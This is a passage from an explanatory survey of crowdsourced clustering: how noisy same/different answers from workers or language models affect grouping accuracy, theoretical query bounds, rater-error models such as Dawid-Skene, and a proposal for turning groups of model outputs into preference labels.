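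Asking about three items at once also makes the answers more accurate. Suppose a worker sees three pictures of one species and misjudges each pair 20% of the time. Her most likely mistake is to get one pair wrong, so that A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. She can't enter this contradiction in a three-item question, because the only options are that all three match, that one is the odd one out, or that all three differ. So she has to think again. If she always resolved such contradictions correctly, the share of wrong pair answers would fall from 20% to about 7%.

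Real workers don't always resolve them correctly, and the measured improvement was smaller. Korlakai Vinayak's doctoral thesis, *Graph Clustering* (2018), describes two experiments on Mechanical Turk. One used 473 pictures of three dog breeds. The other used 342 bird pictures, mostly of five species, with 50 others mixed in as outliers. The VI scores below come from spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a network into groups with few links between them.

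| | Dogs, two items | Dogs, three items | Birds, two items | Birds, three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per question | 8.4 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Different pairs answered | 8,630 | 17,626 | 8,319 | 14,773 |
| Wrong pair answers | 25.2% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| VI | 0.697 | 0.347 | 1.294 | 0.871 |

When there were only enough three-item questions to give about as many pair answers as the two-item questions, VI was 0.569 for the dogs and 1.130 for the birds. So the gain came partly from better answers and partly from more answers.

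However, the three answers aren't independent, because a worker who misjudges picture A may get both of its pairs wrong. Korlakai Vinayak handles this in her proof by splitting each three-item answer at random among three networks, one pair to each, so that the links within any one network are independent. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for an equal number of equally accurate two-item answers. In practice, the extra answers and lower error rate more than made up for this.

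The thesis also describes an error that three-item questions barely reduce. Workers labelled a least tern and an Arctic tern "same" about 66% of the time with two-item questions and about 63% with three-item questions, while confusion between cardinals and green jays fell from 15% to 6%. Having to give consistent answers helps a worker who makes a mistake on one pair, but a worker who can't tell the two terns apart can call them all the same without contradicting herself. On the full set of three-item answers, every clustering method found four groups of birds, although there were five species.

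In the conference's published reviews of *Crowdsourced Clustering*, one reviewer was not convinced that three-item questions are better in general, since they might take much longer to answer on harder material. Another pointed out that the paper leaves out differences in workers' ability and bias, and asked what happens with more than three items.

In *Clustering Without Knowing How To*, Likhobaba, Fedulov and Ustalov (2022) used Gomes and colleagues' method to group clothes by style. In early tests, three to eight pictures per screen worked best. With more, workers made mistakes such as missing some of the similar items. But showing fewer pictures at a time requires more screens. With eight pictures per screen, their formula puts each of 2,000 dresses on about 40 screens, compared with six in Gomes and colleagues' bird experiment. Showing fewer pictures also gives workers less context,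 and may bring back the problem with the kitchens.

### Choosing the next question as answers arrive

All these methods choose their questions at random and in advance, so they tend to lose small groups, whose members rarely appear in the same question. Chen, Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi designed a method that chooses each question based on earlier answers (*Crowdsourced clustering via active querying*, AIhub, 2024). It compares each new item with a representative of every group found so far, putting the same question to different workers until the majority is clear enough. If the item matches no representative, it starts a new group. In a test with 20 small groups of birds, this method worked much better than random questions.

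This design is also less fragile than linking items in chains. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) analyses a similar procedure in which a language model makes the comparisons. A wrong "different" makes an item start a new group, but later members of its true group are compared with the older representative first and join that group. A single wrong "same" also misplaces only one item, because the procedure never compares later items with it. With connected components, the same mistake could merge two whole groups.

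Chen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if workers are wrong less than half the time. Workers were wrong about the two terns more than half the time, so asking more people would only make the method more likely to group the birds together.

On the dogs, the method separated poodles with different haircuts and split off some unusual-looking Norfolk terriers. The researchers present this as an advantage because the method picks up finer differences, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted the dogs grouped by breed.

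### Raters who sort by different criteria

It is unclear what "same" was supposed to mean for the poodles. Jain, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *It's just a matter of perspective(s)*, asked 20 workers to sort 25 simple images that varied in shape, colour and size. Of these workers, 85% sorted by shape, 10% by colour and 5% by size. Those who chose shape also differed in how finely they divided it. Some put all the polygons in one group, while others separated the triangles from the rectangles.

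Gomes and colleagues designed atomic groups for this situation, but a requester can't tell from them which division to use. Jain and colleagues ran the method on five of these sortings, two by shape, two by colour and one by size. It returned small shapes, big triangles and big rectangles, a mix of size and shape that no worker had used.

Their alternative, ORCHESTRA, keeps each worker's sorting whole instead of breaking it into pairs. Two sortings are compatible if any two of their groups are separate, identical, or one inside the other. For example, a group of triangles is compatible with a group of polygons that contains it, but not with a group of red things that includes only some of the triangles and also some circles. The algorithm finds the largest set of mutually compatible sortings, arranges their groups in a tree from broad to narrow, and picks the level of detail that workers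 were most likely to choose.

At equal cost, ORCHESTRA had an average VI of 1.241 on scenes, against 1.408 for Gomes and colleagues' method. On 20 categories from ImageNet, the scores were 1.021 and 1.146. These are modest improvements on small samples of 115 images, and Gomes and colleagues' method did slightly better in one of the five runs on scenes. Once ORCHESTRA has found the groups, workers can place the remaining images next to examples from each group. This cost about a sixth as much per image because it needed fewer workers and paid them less.

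ORCHESTRA finds the most popular criterion, which may not be the one the requester wanted. A requester who wanted the images sorted by colour would have got them sorted by shape. Telling workers which criterion to use, as Gomes and colleagues did with species, would be simpler, but it works only if the requester can describe the criterion and the workers can see it.

Sometimes the requester can't describe how items should be grouped. Likhobaba and colleagues chose clothing style because it is hard to define but most people can judge it. No expert could supply correct answers, so they tested the groups by showing new workers some items from one group and one item from another, and asking which didn't belong. Workers picked the odd one out 83% of the time for dresses and 88% for shoes.

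This shows that other people could see what the items in each group had in common, which is probably enough for a shop that wants to recommend similar dresses. It is less helpful for fine distinctions, because the intruder came from a randomly chosen group and was often easy to spot. The judges also came from the same kind of crowd as the sorters. If the sorters had merged two species of tern, the judges would find nothing wrong with a group containing both.

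### Language models as raters

Language models now answer same/different questions too, mostly about text. Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, used one to group short texts such as messages to a bank. Software that groups texts by similarity can easily confuse a request for a refund with a question about why a refund is late, because the two use nearly the same words. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash about selected pairs and used its answers to correct the groups.

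Across nine datasets, the model's "same" answers were right for 88.9% of pairs and its "different" answers for 97.8%. The gap may reflect how the pairs were chosen rather than a better ability to notice differences. The "same" answers came from texts that the software had already rated as similar, where mistakes are easy to make, while the "different" answers came from texts chosen to be far apart.

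With 11% of "same" answers wrong, treating every answer as a rule is dangerous. Nie and colleagues still join linked texts into sets, but they only charge a penalty for splitting a set up:

penalty = (m − largest part)/(m − 1)

where m is the number of texts in the set, and the largest part is the number that end up together. If one wrong link has joined two true groups of five, keeping them apart costs (10 − 5)/9, or about 0.56. The penalty can never exceed 1, however large the set is. If the texts themselves look different enough, the algorithm pays the penalty and keeps the groups separate.

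On the bank messages, the software put 63.8% of texts in the right group without the language model's help. A method that had to obey every answer from the language model got 56.3%. With penalties, the same answers raised accuracy to 69.3%. Gains on the other eight datasets ranged from about 2 to 9.5 percentage points, and average accuracy over all nine rose from 53.1% to 58.8%.

Other researchers avoid asking whether two items are the same. *Metric k-clustering using only Weak Comparison Oracles* (Raychaudhury, Esmailpour and Galhotra, 2026) presents algorithms that need only noisy answers about which of two pairs of items is closer together, and suggests language models as a cheap source of those answers. A rater then doesn't have to decide how alike two items must be to count as the same, but still has to decide which feature to compare, such as shape or colour.

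Using one language model for every question removes much of the disagreement between raters, but also the information in that disagreement. Gomes and colleagues could discover separate criteria because different people had used them. If a single model treats late refunds and refund requests as the same, it will probably do so for many pairs of messages, and the resulting links will support each other. Repeated errors like these would violate an assumption behind one of Nie and colleagues' guarantees, that errors in different sets are independent.

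## What must be true of raters' errors for grouping to work?

Every grouping method described so far tolerates some wrong answers, but how many depends on where the errors fall. This is easiest to see in a simple mathematical model. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) proposed a model that much later work has adopted. It replaces the crowd with a "faulty oracle", a source of same/different answers that are sometimes wrong.

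The requester has n items that belong to k hidden groups, and she doesn't know k. She can ask whether any two items belong to the same group. Each answer is wrong with probability p, which is below 1/2, so the answers are better than coin tosses. Errors on different pairs are independent. Errors are also persistent, so asking about the same pair again never helps.

Persistence can be reasonable to assume even though a second worker can disagree with the first, because the "answer" in the model can be the majority verdict of ten workers, and ten more may well reach the same verdict. In an earlier paper, *Clustering via Crowdsourcing* (2016), Mazumdar and Saha point out that workers often consult the same source, such as Google, and repeat its mistakes. They cite experiments in which asking again removed only about 20% of errors.

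### How many questions it takes

Suppose first that raters make no mistakes, and that the requester sorts n photographs into k groups by comparing each new photograph with one member of each group in turn. An answer of "different" rules out only one group, so if she stops with two groups untried, the photograph could be in either. Each photograph may therefore need about k questions, and the whole collection about nk.

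When answers can be wrong, one comparison with each group is too few. She can't usefully repeat a question, but she can compare the photograph with several members of the group. If it belongs there, a share of about 1 − p of the answers will be "same", and if it doesn't, the share will be about p. The gap between the two is 1 − 2p. After m answers, chance typically moves a share up or down by about 1/(2√m), so it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² comparisons before the gap stands out. Multiplying by k groups and n items gives

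number of questions ≈ nk/(1 − 2p)²

Mazumdar and Saha proved that, unless the groups are very uneven in size, every method needs at least a constant multiple of this number, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. With fewer questions, many items are compared so few times with most of the groups that the answers about them look much like those about an item that belongs to no group.

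They also found a method that needs only about log n times as many. Raters first compare every pair in a small sample, and the method searches for a set of items whose pairs got many more "same" than "different" answers. Once such a set is large enough, it is almost certainly part of one true group. Raters then compare each remaining item with some of the set's members, and the majority answer decides whether the item belongs to that group.

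For 1,000 items in 20 groups, the cost rises quickly as raters get closer to guessing:

| Chance of a wrong answer, p | Questions needed, constants dropped | Chance of placing one last item correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 31,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 500,000 | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 2,000,000 | about a third |

A thousand items form only 499,500 different pairs, so at p = 0.45 the requester would run out of pairs to ask about long before she had enough answers. But the middle column leaves out constants that are far from 1. The constant is 1/160 in the proof of the lower bound and 96 in the guarantee for the method, so the column shows how fast the number of questions grows and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many she needs.

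The last column doesn't depend on those constants. It gives the chance that an item's answers fit its own group best, assuming 20 groups of 50, answers for every pair, and the other 999 items already in the right groups. At p = 0.45, the item gets about 27 "same" answers when compared with its own group and 22 or 23 when compared with a typical other group. With 19 other groups, one of them usually fits better by luck.

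Peng and Zhang (2021) also point out, in *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle*, that when answers are barely better than guesses, there are too few pairs of items to recover even two groups. This happens once 1 − 2p falls well below 1/√n, where p is the probability that an answer is wrong and n is the number of items. For 1,000 items, the threshold is a p of about 0.484.

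When a distinction is fine, p is likely to be close to 1/2, and a small improvement in how well raters see the difference can replace a great many extra answers. Lowering p from 0.45 to 0.4 cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of 4, and lowering it from 0.45 to 0.1 cuts the number by a factor of 64. A requester in this position should probably spend money on sharper photographs, or on showing workers where to look, before paying for more votes.

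Later work has narrowed the gap between the two bounds. Xia and Huang (2022), in *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit*, replaced the k log n in the upper bound with k + log n, which is about 27 instead of 138 in this example. Their method guesses each item's group from a few queries, checks the guess, and tries again only for items that fail the check. But the guarantee has a second term containing the eighth power of k, which is over 25 billion for 20 groups, so the improvement matters only for enormous collections. The original lower bound still stands, and *Improved Algorithms for Clustering with Noisy Distance Oracles* (2026) uses it to prove a limit for a related problem.

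### When raters answer "same" too readily

Using a single p assumes that missed matches and missed differences are equally common. In the car project, workers mostly missed differences. To allow for this, let s be the chance that raters answer "same" about two items from the same group, and d the chance that they answer "same" about two items from different groups.

Teo, Karthik and colleagues (2026) study this version in *Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations*, with both rates unknown and repeated questions permitted. The number of questions needed grows as 1/(s − d)² as s and d get closer. If both kinds of error are equally common, s − d is 1 − 2p. If raters instead answer "same" for 95% of matching pairs and 85% of non-matching ones, they are wrong on only 5% of matching pairs, but the gap is 0.1, the same as when p = 0.45.

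Teo and colleagues assume that raters are right more than half the time on both kinds of pair, but this isn't strictly necessary. Workers called two species of tern "same" about 66% of the time. If they called two birds of one species "same" 90% of the time, a method that compared those rates could separate the species where a majority vote would fail. Mukherjee, Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model*, give a method for networks of such answers. It requires only that raters say "same" more often for pairs from the same group than for pairs from different groups (s > d), provided the groups are large enough.

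If s and d are equal, no method can recover the groups. Suppose nobody can see the badge that separates two trims, and raters answer "same" for 90% of pairs whether or not the badges match. The probability of each answer is then the same whether the photographs show one trim or two, so any set of answers, however large, is exactly as likely under one grouping as under the other.

An average error rate can hide this. In the example of 20 groups of 50, suppose raters answer every question correctly except that they can't tell two of the groups apart. Only 2,500 of the 499,500 pairs have one item from each of those two groups, so the crowd is right 99.5% of the time and still merges them. A good score on gold questions is therefore weak evidence that a crowd can find a particular distinction, unless the gold questions test that distinction.

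We should also expect wrong merges in the results. Teo and colleagues show that the closest alternative to the true grouping always merges two groups or splits one. In their example of hospital records, a wrong merge combines two patients into one. When Mazumdar and Saha tried a faster version of their method on real and simulated data, 70% to 90% of the pairs it got wrong were items from different groups that it had merged.

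### Groups that are too small

Persistent errors cause particular trouble for rare categories. In an example from Mazumdar and Saha, all but three items have already been grouped. Either A and B belong together and C is on its own, or B and C belong together and A is on its own, and both possibilities are equally likely.

Only two questions can help, A with B and B with C, because every other question has the same correct answer under both possible groupings. With p = 0.1, both answers are right 81% of the time, and the requester finds the correct grouping. Both are wrong 1% of the time, and she picks the wrong grouping. The other 18% of the time the answers conflict and she has to guess, so she is wrong another 9% of the time. She therefore fails 10% of the time, however many other questions she asks.

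A larger group avoids this problem because each member provides a new comparison. Mazumdar and Saha's guarantee covers groups of at least about log n/(1 − 2p)² items. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the minimum group size is about 11 at p = 0.1 and about 170 at p = 0.4.

Computing time is a further restriction because their search for a set of matching items becomes extremely slow in large collections. Faster methods generally need groups of about √n items or more. Earlier fast methods could also miss the large groups when there were too many small ones, but Mukherjee and colleagues' method overcomes this problem.

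None of this applies if asking another person about the same pair gives an independent answer. In that case, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of First Heuristics of Crowdsourced Entity Resolution* (2017), asking about log n people each question and taking the majority answer brings the error rate close to zero. Much therefore depends on whether different people's mistakes are independent, as noise models for preference labels usually assume.

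### What more raters can fix

Three hypothetical crowds answer same/different questions by majority vote. In the first, each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. In the second, each is right 45% of the time, also independently. In the third, each is again right 60% of the time, but all the raters are wrong together on 20% of the questions and independently right 75% of the time on the rest.

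| Number of raters | 60% accurate, independent | 45% accurate, independent | 60% accurate, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 15 | 79% | 35% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 80% |

The second crowd gets worse as it grows, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. With 15 raters, the first and third crowds look equally good, but the third can never exceed 80% accuracy. A requester who judged the crowds by agreement would prefer the third, because any two of its members agree on 70% of questions, compared with 52% in the first.

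In practice, majority voting sometimes increases errors. Mazumdar and Saha counted the errors in Mechanical Turk workers' answers about three sets of images, first using one worker's answer for each pair and then using the majority answer.

| Images | Pairs | Errors, first answer only | Errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in Paris and Barcelona | 35,245 | 2,654 | 3,696 |
| Gymnasts | 4,371 | 310 | 449 |
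| Captchas showing four-digit numbers | 29,890 | 241 | 201 |

Voting raised the number of errors by 39% on the landmarks, with ten answers per pair, and by 45% on the gymnasts, with five. It reduced errors only on the captchas. Answering "different" for every gymnast pair would have produced 449 errors, one for each pair that truly matches, and the majority vote made exactly as many. On the landmarks, the same strategy would have produced 3,738 errors, barely more than the vote did.

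Mazumdar and Saha blame correlated answers. If workers only copied one another, extra answers would neither help nor hurt. For a vote to do worse than one worker, there must be pairs that most workers get wrong. On those pairs, a single worker is sometimes right by luck, but the majority hardly ever is. Two photographs of a cathedral from opposite sides could easily be such a pair, as could two pictures of a gymnast who is upside down in one of them.

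*Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd* (Gruenheid, Nushi and colleagues, 2015) collected the answers about landmark photographs from 545 hired workers, only 19 of whom differed significantly from the average in quality. This suggests that the photographs caused most of the errors, and that removing bad workers wouldn't have helped much.

Questions about other pairs can repair some of these errors. Gruenheid and colleagues use the example of a baby seal, an adult seal, a baby sea lion and an adult sea lion. Workers match each baby with the adult of its species, but vote three to two that the babies are the same, because they look alike. If the requester accepts each majority as final, all four animals end up in one group. Gruenheid and colleagues keep the vote counts instead, so three to two is only weak evidence. A comparison of the two adults, which are easier to tell apart, can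 outweigh it. *Select Your Questions Wisely* (2017) also treats the share of "same" votes as a measure of doubt. Its method selects the next question that would most improve the grouping's reliability, and the paper reports 15% better quality at half the cost.

Grouping has this advantage over labelling items one at a time only when there is an easier pair to ask about. The seals provide one because they look different as adults, but there may be none for two car trims that differ only by a tiny badge, unless one of the photographs is a close-up.

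### Estimating raters' errors without reference labels

If raters differ in quality, it helps to know which ones to trust. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to find out without gold questions. According to *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013), they wanted to study how clinicians reach different diagnoses from the same medical chart.

The Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. For same/different questions, the table is determined by how often she answers "same" when a pair matches and how often she does so when it doesn't. The usual procedure starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates every rater's table as if that guess were correct. It then uses the tables to estimate the probability of each label, re-estimates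 the tables from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Weighting answers by each rater's error rates can overturn a majority. Suppose two raters each answer "same" for 90% of matching pairs and 60% of non-matching ones, while a third answers "different" for 90% of non-matching pairs and 10% of matching ones. The first two answer "same" for a pair and the third answers "different". Each "same" is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the pair matches as if it doesn't, so the two together are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as likely. The "different" is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the pair doesn't match. If matching and non-matching pairs are equally common, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the items are different.

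It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any correct answers, but the raters' agreement contains the information. It is easiest to see in what *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) calls the one-coin model, where each rater has a single accuracy for all questions. Suppose matches and non-matches each make up half the pairs. Raters A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If g is the share of pairs on which two raters agree, and their errors are independent, A's accuracy a satisfies

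(2a − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1)/(2g_BC − 1)

The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Raters that bad would agree with each other exactly as often. The requester has to assume that her raters are mostly better than chance, because she can't prove it from their answers.

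She also has to assume that raters' errors are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption, and adds that the model has still proved very useful. When the assumption fails badly, the estimates can rank the best rater last. Say A and B are each right 70% of the time but make exactly the same mistakes, while C is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 66% of pairs. The formula then gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C only 66%.

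A third assumption of the model, especially important for fine distinctions, is that a rater is equally good on all items with the same true label, as *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes. For example, "different" pairs include both a pickup next to a sports car and two trims that differ by a badge. A rater who scores well on the easy pairs gets the same weight on the hard ones, where she may be guessing. Some extensions give each item its own difficulty, but they also have to estimate it from the raters' answers.

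As in Bayesian crowdclustering, the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so the starting guess matters. *Spectral Methods meet EM* reports better results when the first estimates come from a separate calculation than when they are random. The procedure also needs enough answers from each rater to estimate that rater's error rate. About half of the landmark workers did 20 tasks or fewer, so estimates of their error rates would have been rough.

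### Limiting the number of errors instead

DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani (2023), in *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle*, avoid independence altogether. They allow at most ℓ wrong answers in total, but let an imaginary adversary decide where those fall. Errors aren't persistent, so the requester can repeat a question until one answer has come up ℓ + 1 times, which a wrong answer never can. She needs at most

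(ℓ + 1)(nk − k(k + 1)/2) + ℓ

questions, and the grouping is then certain to be right. For 1,000 items in 20 groups, that is 19,790 questions if there are no errors and 217,700 if there can be ten.

A requester probably could not promise such a limit. A crowd with a 2% error rate would make about 400 mistakes in the first 20,000 questions. Allowing for 400 mistakes raises the number of questions to nearly 8 million, and the same crowd would make far more than 400 mistakes in answering them. If nobody can see a difference, the crowd exceeds the limit even faster, because each repetition of the question adds another wrong answer.

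## Can groups of similar outputs be turned into preference labels?

Suppose a crowd correctly sorts the twenty answers about combining two medicines into twelve that say the combination is safe and eight that say it isn't. If the medical facts were reversed, the other group would be right, but the same pairs of answers would still match. The raters would make the same 190 same/different judgments in both cases, so those judgments can't show which group a language model should learn from.

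Adding groups increases the number of possible rankings. Six groups can be ranked from best to worst in 720 ways, and the same/different answers fit all of them equally well.

### What same/different answers leave open

*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) states this limit for a program that learns to sort items into two classes from same/different labels alone. Let e_pair be the share of pairs for which the program is wrong about "same" or "different". If someone then names the two classes the better way round, the share of single items that it gets wrong is

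e = 1/2 − √(1 − 2e_pair)/2

If the program is wrong about 18% of pairs, the square root is 0.8 and e is 0.1. It therefore labels 90% of items correctly with the names one way round and 10% with the names swapped. The pairs determine where the boundary between the two groups lies, but not which name belongs to which group.

A few reference labels are enough to decide which name belongs to which group. If the program's boundary is right for 90% of items, three randomly chosen items with reference labels will identify the correct names 97% of the time, and seven will do so 99.7% of the time.

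The paper also shows that a requester who knows which class is larger needs no reference labels. For the medicines, that would mean trusting the twelve answers over the eight, which works only if the model that wrote the answers is usually right about this question. Developers often can't assume this for the questions where they most need labels. When the classes are equal in size, the paper calls it "hopeless" to tell from pairs alone which class is which.

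Published accuracy figures can hide a method's failure to learn which cluster belongs to which class. *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (2024) notes that pairs don't fully identify a classifier, and it matches the learned clusters to the classes afterwards. A score computed after such matching measures only how well the clusters separate the classes.

Comparisons can also supply the direction. In *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels*, Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) trained programs on pairs with two labels, one for whether the items were in the same class and one for which item was more likely to be in the positive class. The labels complement each other because a comparison orders the items but doesn't show whether they are in the same class. Using both gave higher accuracy than comparisons alone on all eight datasets, and higher accuracy than same/different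 labels alone on six. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 90.2% with both, 70.6% with comparisons alone and 83.9% with same/different labels alone.

Same/different labels did so well alone because the researchers told the program that 70% of the items were positive, which identified the larger group as the positive one. The method's formula divides by the difference between the two classes' shares, so it breaks down when the shares are equal. The researchers generated every label from the true classes, so the results don't show how well the method works when raters make mistakes.

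*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) studies comparisons supplied by a crowd, mainly through simulations of subjective tasks such as judging how toxic a comment is. It scores items with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser drops some. Under most conditions, this gave less random error than a majority vote on each item and was less likely to inflate bias, but it didn't remove the bias. The paper defines the right answer as the average opinion in the population, which is reasonable for toxicity but not for the medicines, where a persuasive wrong answer could win most of its comparisons.

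### A procedure for 60 answers

The crowd could group similar outputs, and an expert could say which groups are better. This is a proposal rather than an established method, though researchers have tried several of its parts.

1. Sample many outputs from a language model for one prompt.
2. Ask raters to group them by one stated feature, such as the same final answer, the same claim or the same step in the reasoning.
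3. Ask an expert to label one or two outputs from each group as good or bad.
4. Record a preference for each output in a good group over each output in a bad group.

Suppose a patient asks what to do about a missed dose of a medicine. A developer samples 60 answers, and raters sort them into six groups of ten by what they recommend, such as taking the dose at once, skipping it or doubling the next one. A pharmacist reads one answer from each group and marks three groups as good and three as bad. Pairing each of the 30 answers in the good groups with each of the 30 in the bad groups gives 900 preference labels from six expert judgements. If each judgement costs about $16, as the lawyers' judgements did in *JudgmentBench*, each label costs about 11 cents, plus the cost of the grouping.

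Suppose someone labels all 60 answers separately and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. For a pair with one good and one bad answer, both labels are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which gives the correct preference. Exactly one label is wrong 18% of the time, which makes the pair a tie. Both are wrong 1% of the time, which reverses the preference. Wrong labels also create false preferences between answers that are equally good or equally bad.

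Now suppose that the pharmacist labels whole groups and makes one mistake, marking the answers that recommend a double dose as good.

| Number of pairs | 60 separate labels, 90% right | Six group labels, one bad group marked good |
|---|---|---|
| Good/bad pairs, correct preference | 729 | 600 |
| Good/bad pairs, tie | 162 | 300 |
| Good/bad pairs, reversed preference | 9 | 0 |
| Equal pairs, false preference | about 157 | 200 |

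The second column is worse than it looks, because its errors all involve the double-dose answers. In the first column, the errors are scattered over all the groups, so about nine of the ten double-dose answers still have the label "bad" and lose to most of the good ones. In the second column, the double-dose answers win all 200 of their recorded comparisons and tie with every good answer. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that doubling the dose is good advice, since nothing in the data for this prompt contradicts it. The second column has no reversed preferences, but if the pharmacist also marked a good group as bad, all 100 pairs between those two groups would be reversed.

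This difference doesn't show up in average accuracy. If each group label is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the long-run shares of correct, tied and reversed pairs are again 81%, 18% and 1%. But the pharmacist gets all six groups right for only 53% of prompts, and each mistake affects every answer in the group.

The expert could label two answers per group, and a third if the first two labels disagree. If her errors are independent, this raises the chance of getting a group right from 90% to 97%, and the chance of getting all six right from 53% to 84%. It takes about 13 judgements per prompt instead of six. However, this corrects only slips. A pharmacist who believes that doubling the dose is safe will mark every such answer as good, so it would be better to get the second label from another expert.

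### Groups that mix good and bad answers

This section has so far assumed that all the answers in a group are equally good, but raters might instead group answers by style, such as short answers, ones with bullet points and cautious ones. Likhobaba and colleagues told the workers who grouped clothes to look at the whole and ignore small details. That would be bad advice for medical answers, where one sentence can make an otherwise sensible reply dangerous.

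Suppose the groups reflect only style, and half of the answers in each are good. The expert's label for a group depends on which answer she happened to read. If we take one answer from a group marked good and one from a group marked bad, the preference is correct 25% of the time and reversed 25% of the time. In the remaining 50%, both answers are good or both are bad. These labels are no better than chance as evidence about quality, but they consistently favour some styles over others. Over many prompts, these style preferences should average out, unless the experts favour one of the styles.

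Stating the feature clearly should help, because most people can tell whether two answers recommend the same thing. But answers with the same recommendation can still differ in quality. Suppose skipping the dose is right, but two of the ten answers that recommend it also say, wrongly, that the patient can drink alcohol with the medicine. The pharmacist has a 20% chance of seeing this mistake if she reads one of the ten at random, and a 38% chance if she reads two. If she misses it, the two flawed answers are labelled as better than all 30 answers in the bad groups, and never as worse than a good answer. If she finds it and marks the group as bad, eight good answers get the wrong label.

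Grouping by steps in the reasoning would make differences like this easier to notice, but would require many more questions. It would also be harder for untrained raters. Someone who doesn't know the mathematics may not realise that two differently worded steps in a proof are the same, or that a necessary step is missing.

### Programs that group answers by meaning

Raters may not be needed for the grouping at all. Programs already group language models' answers by meaning, often to estimate how reliable an answer is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The researchers then measured how spread out the answers were:

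semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split five and five, it is 0.69.

High entropy was a useful sign that an answer was wrong. When the researchers picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When entropy was calculated from wording instead of meaning, the figure was 69%.

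The program sometimes grouped answers wrongly. For a question about when a television service was launched, it separated answers that said 1998 from those that said 1 October 1998. Whether these are the same depends on how precise the answer has to be, so a program also needs instructions on which differences matter.

Long outputs need an extra step, because two biographies can agree on some facts and disagree on others. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and grouped new answers to those questions. The same approach could work for the procedure above, with an expert labelling claims instead of whole outputs.

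Some methods group answers with less computation. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It starts a group with the first ungrouped answer and adds every other answer whose embedding is similar enough. However, "it is safe" and "it is not safe" can have similar embeddings, so this method could merge the two groups that most need to stay separate.

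In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned groups of similar outputs into preference pairs without any human labels. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt, grouped them by embedding and kept only the largest group. They then trained the model to prefer the answer most similar to the others in that group over the one least similar. This improved the translations and summaries of six small models in nearly every test. One model's score for news summaries, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 16.4 to 20.7.

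Deciding which output to label as better here requires assuming that a typical answer is better than an unusual one. That is plausible for translation, where an odd version is often a bad one, but much less safe for questions of fact, because the most typical answer may be a common mistake.

### When the largest group is wrong

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a simple model of how the largest group of answers can be wrong. When a language model is wrong, it gives one popular wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise some wrong answer of its own. Suppose models are right 40% of the time. If s is 0.3, the popular mistake makes up 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of answers, so the right answer forms the largest group. If s is 0.8, the popular mistake makes up 48% of answers and forms the largest group instead.

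Mistakes can be very concentrated in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

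Repeated samples from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, took eight answers from a small model to each of a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder set, where the model did little better than guessing, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Current models would probably do better on these questions, but may also agree on wrong answers to questions that are hard for them.

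Group size is therefore a poor substitute for an expert's label, and the expert should read an answer from the largest group too. If all 60 answers share a mistake, there is only one group, so the procedure produces no preference labels and the developer needs to get a better answer from somewhere else.

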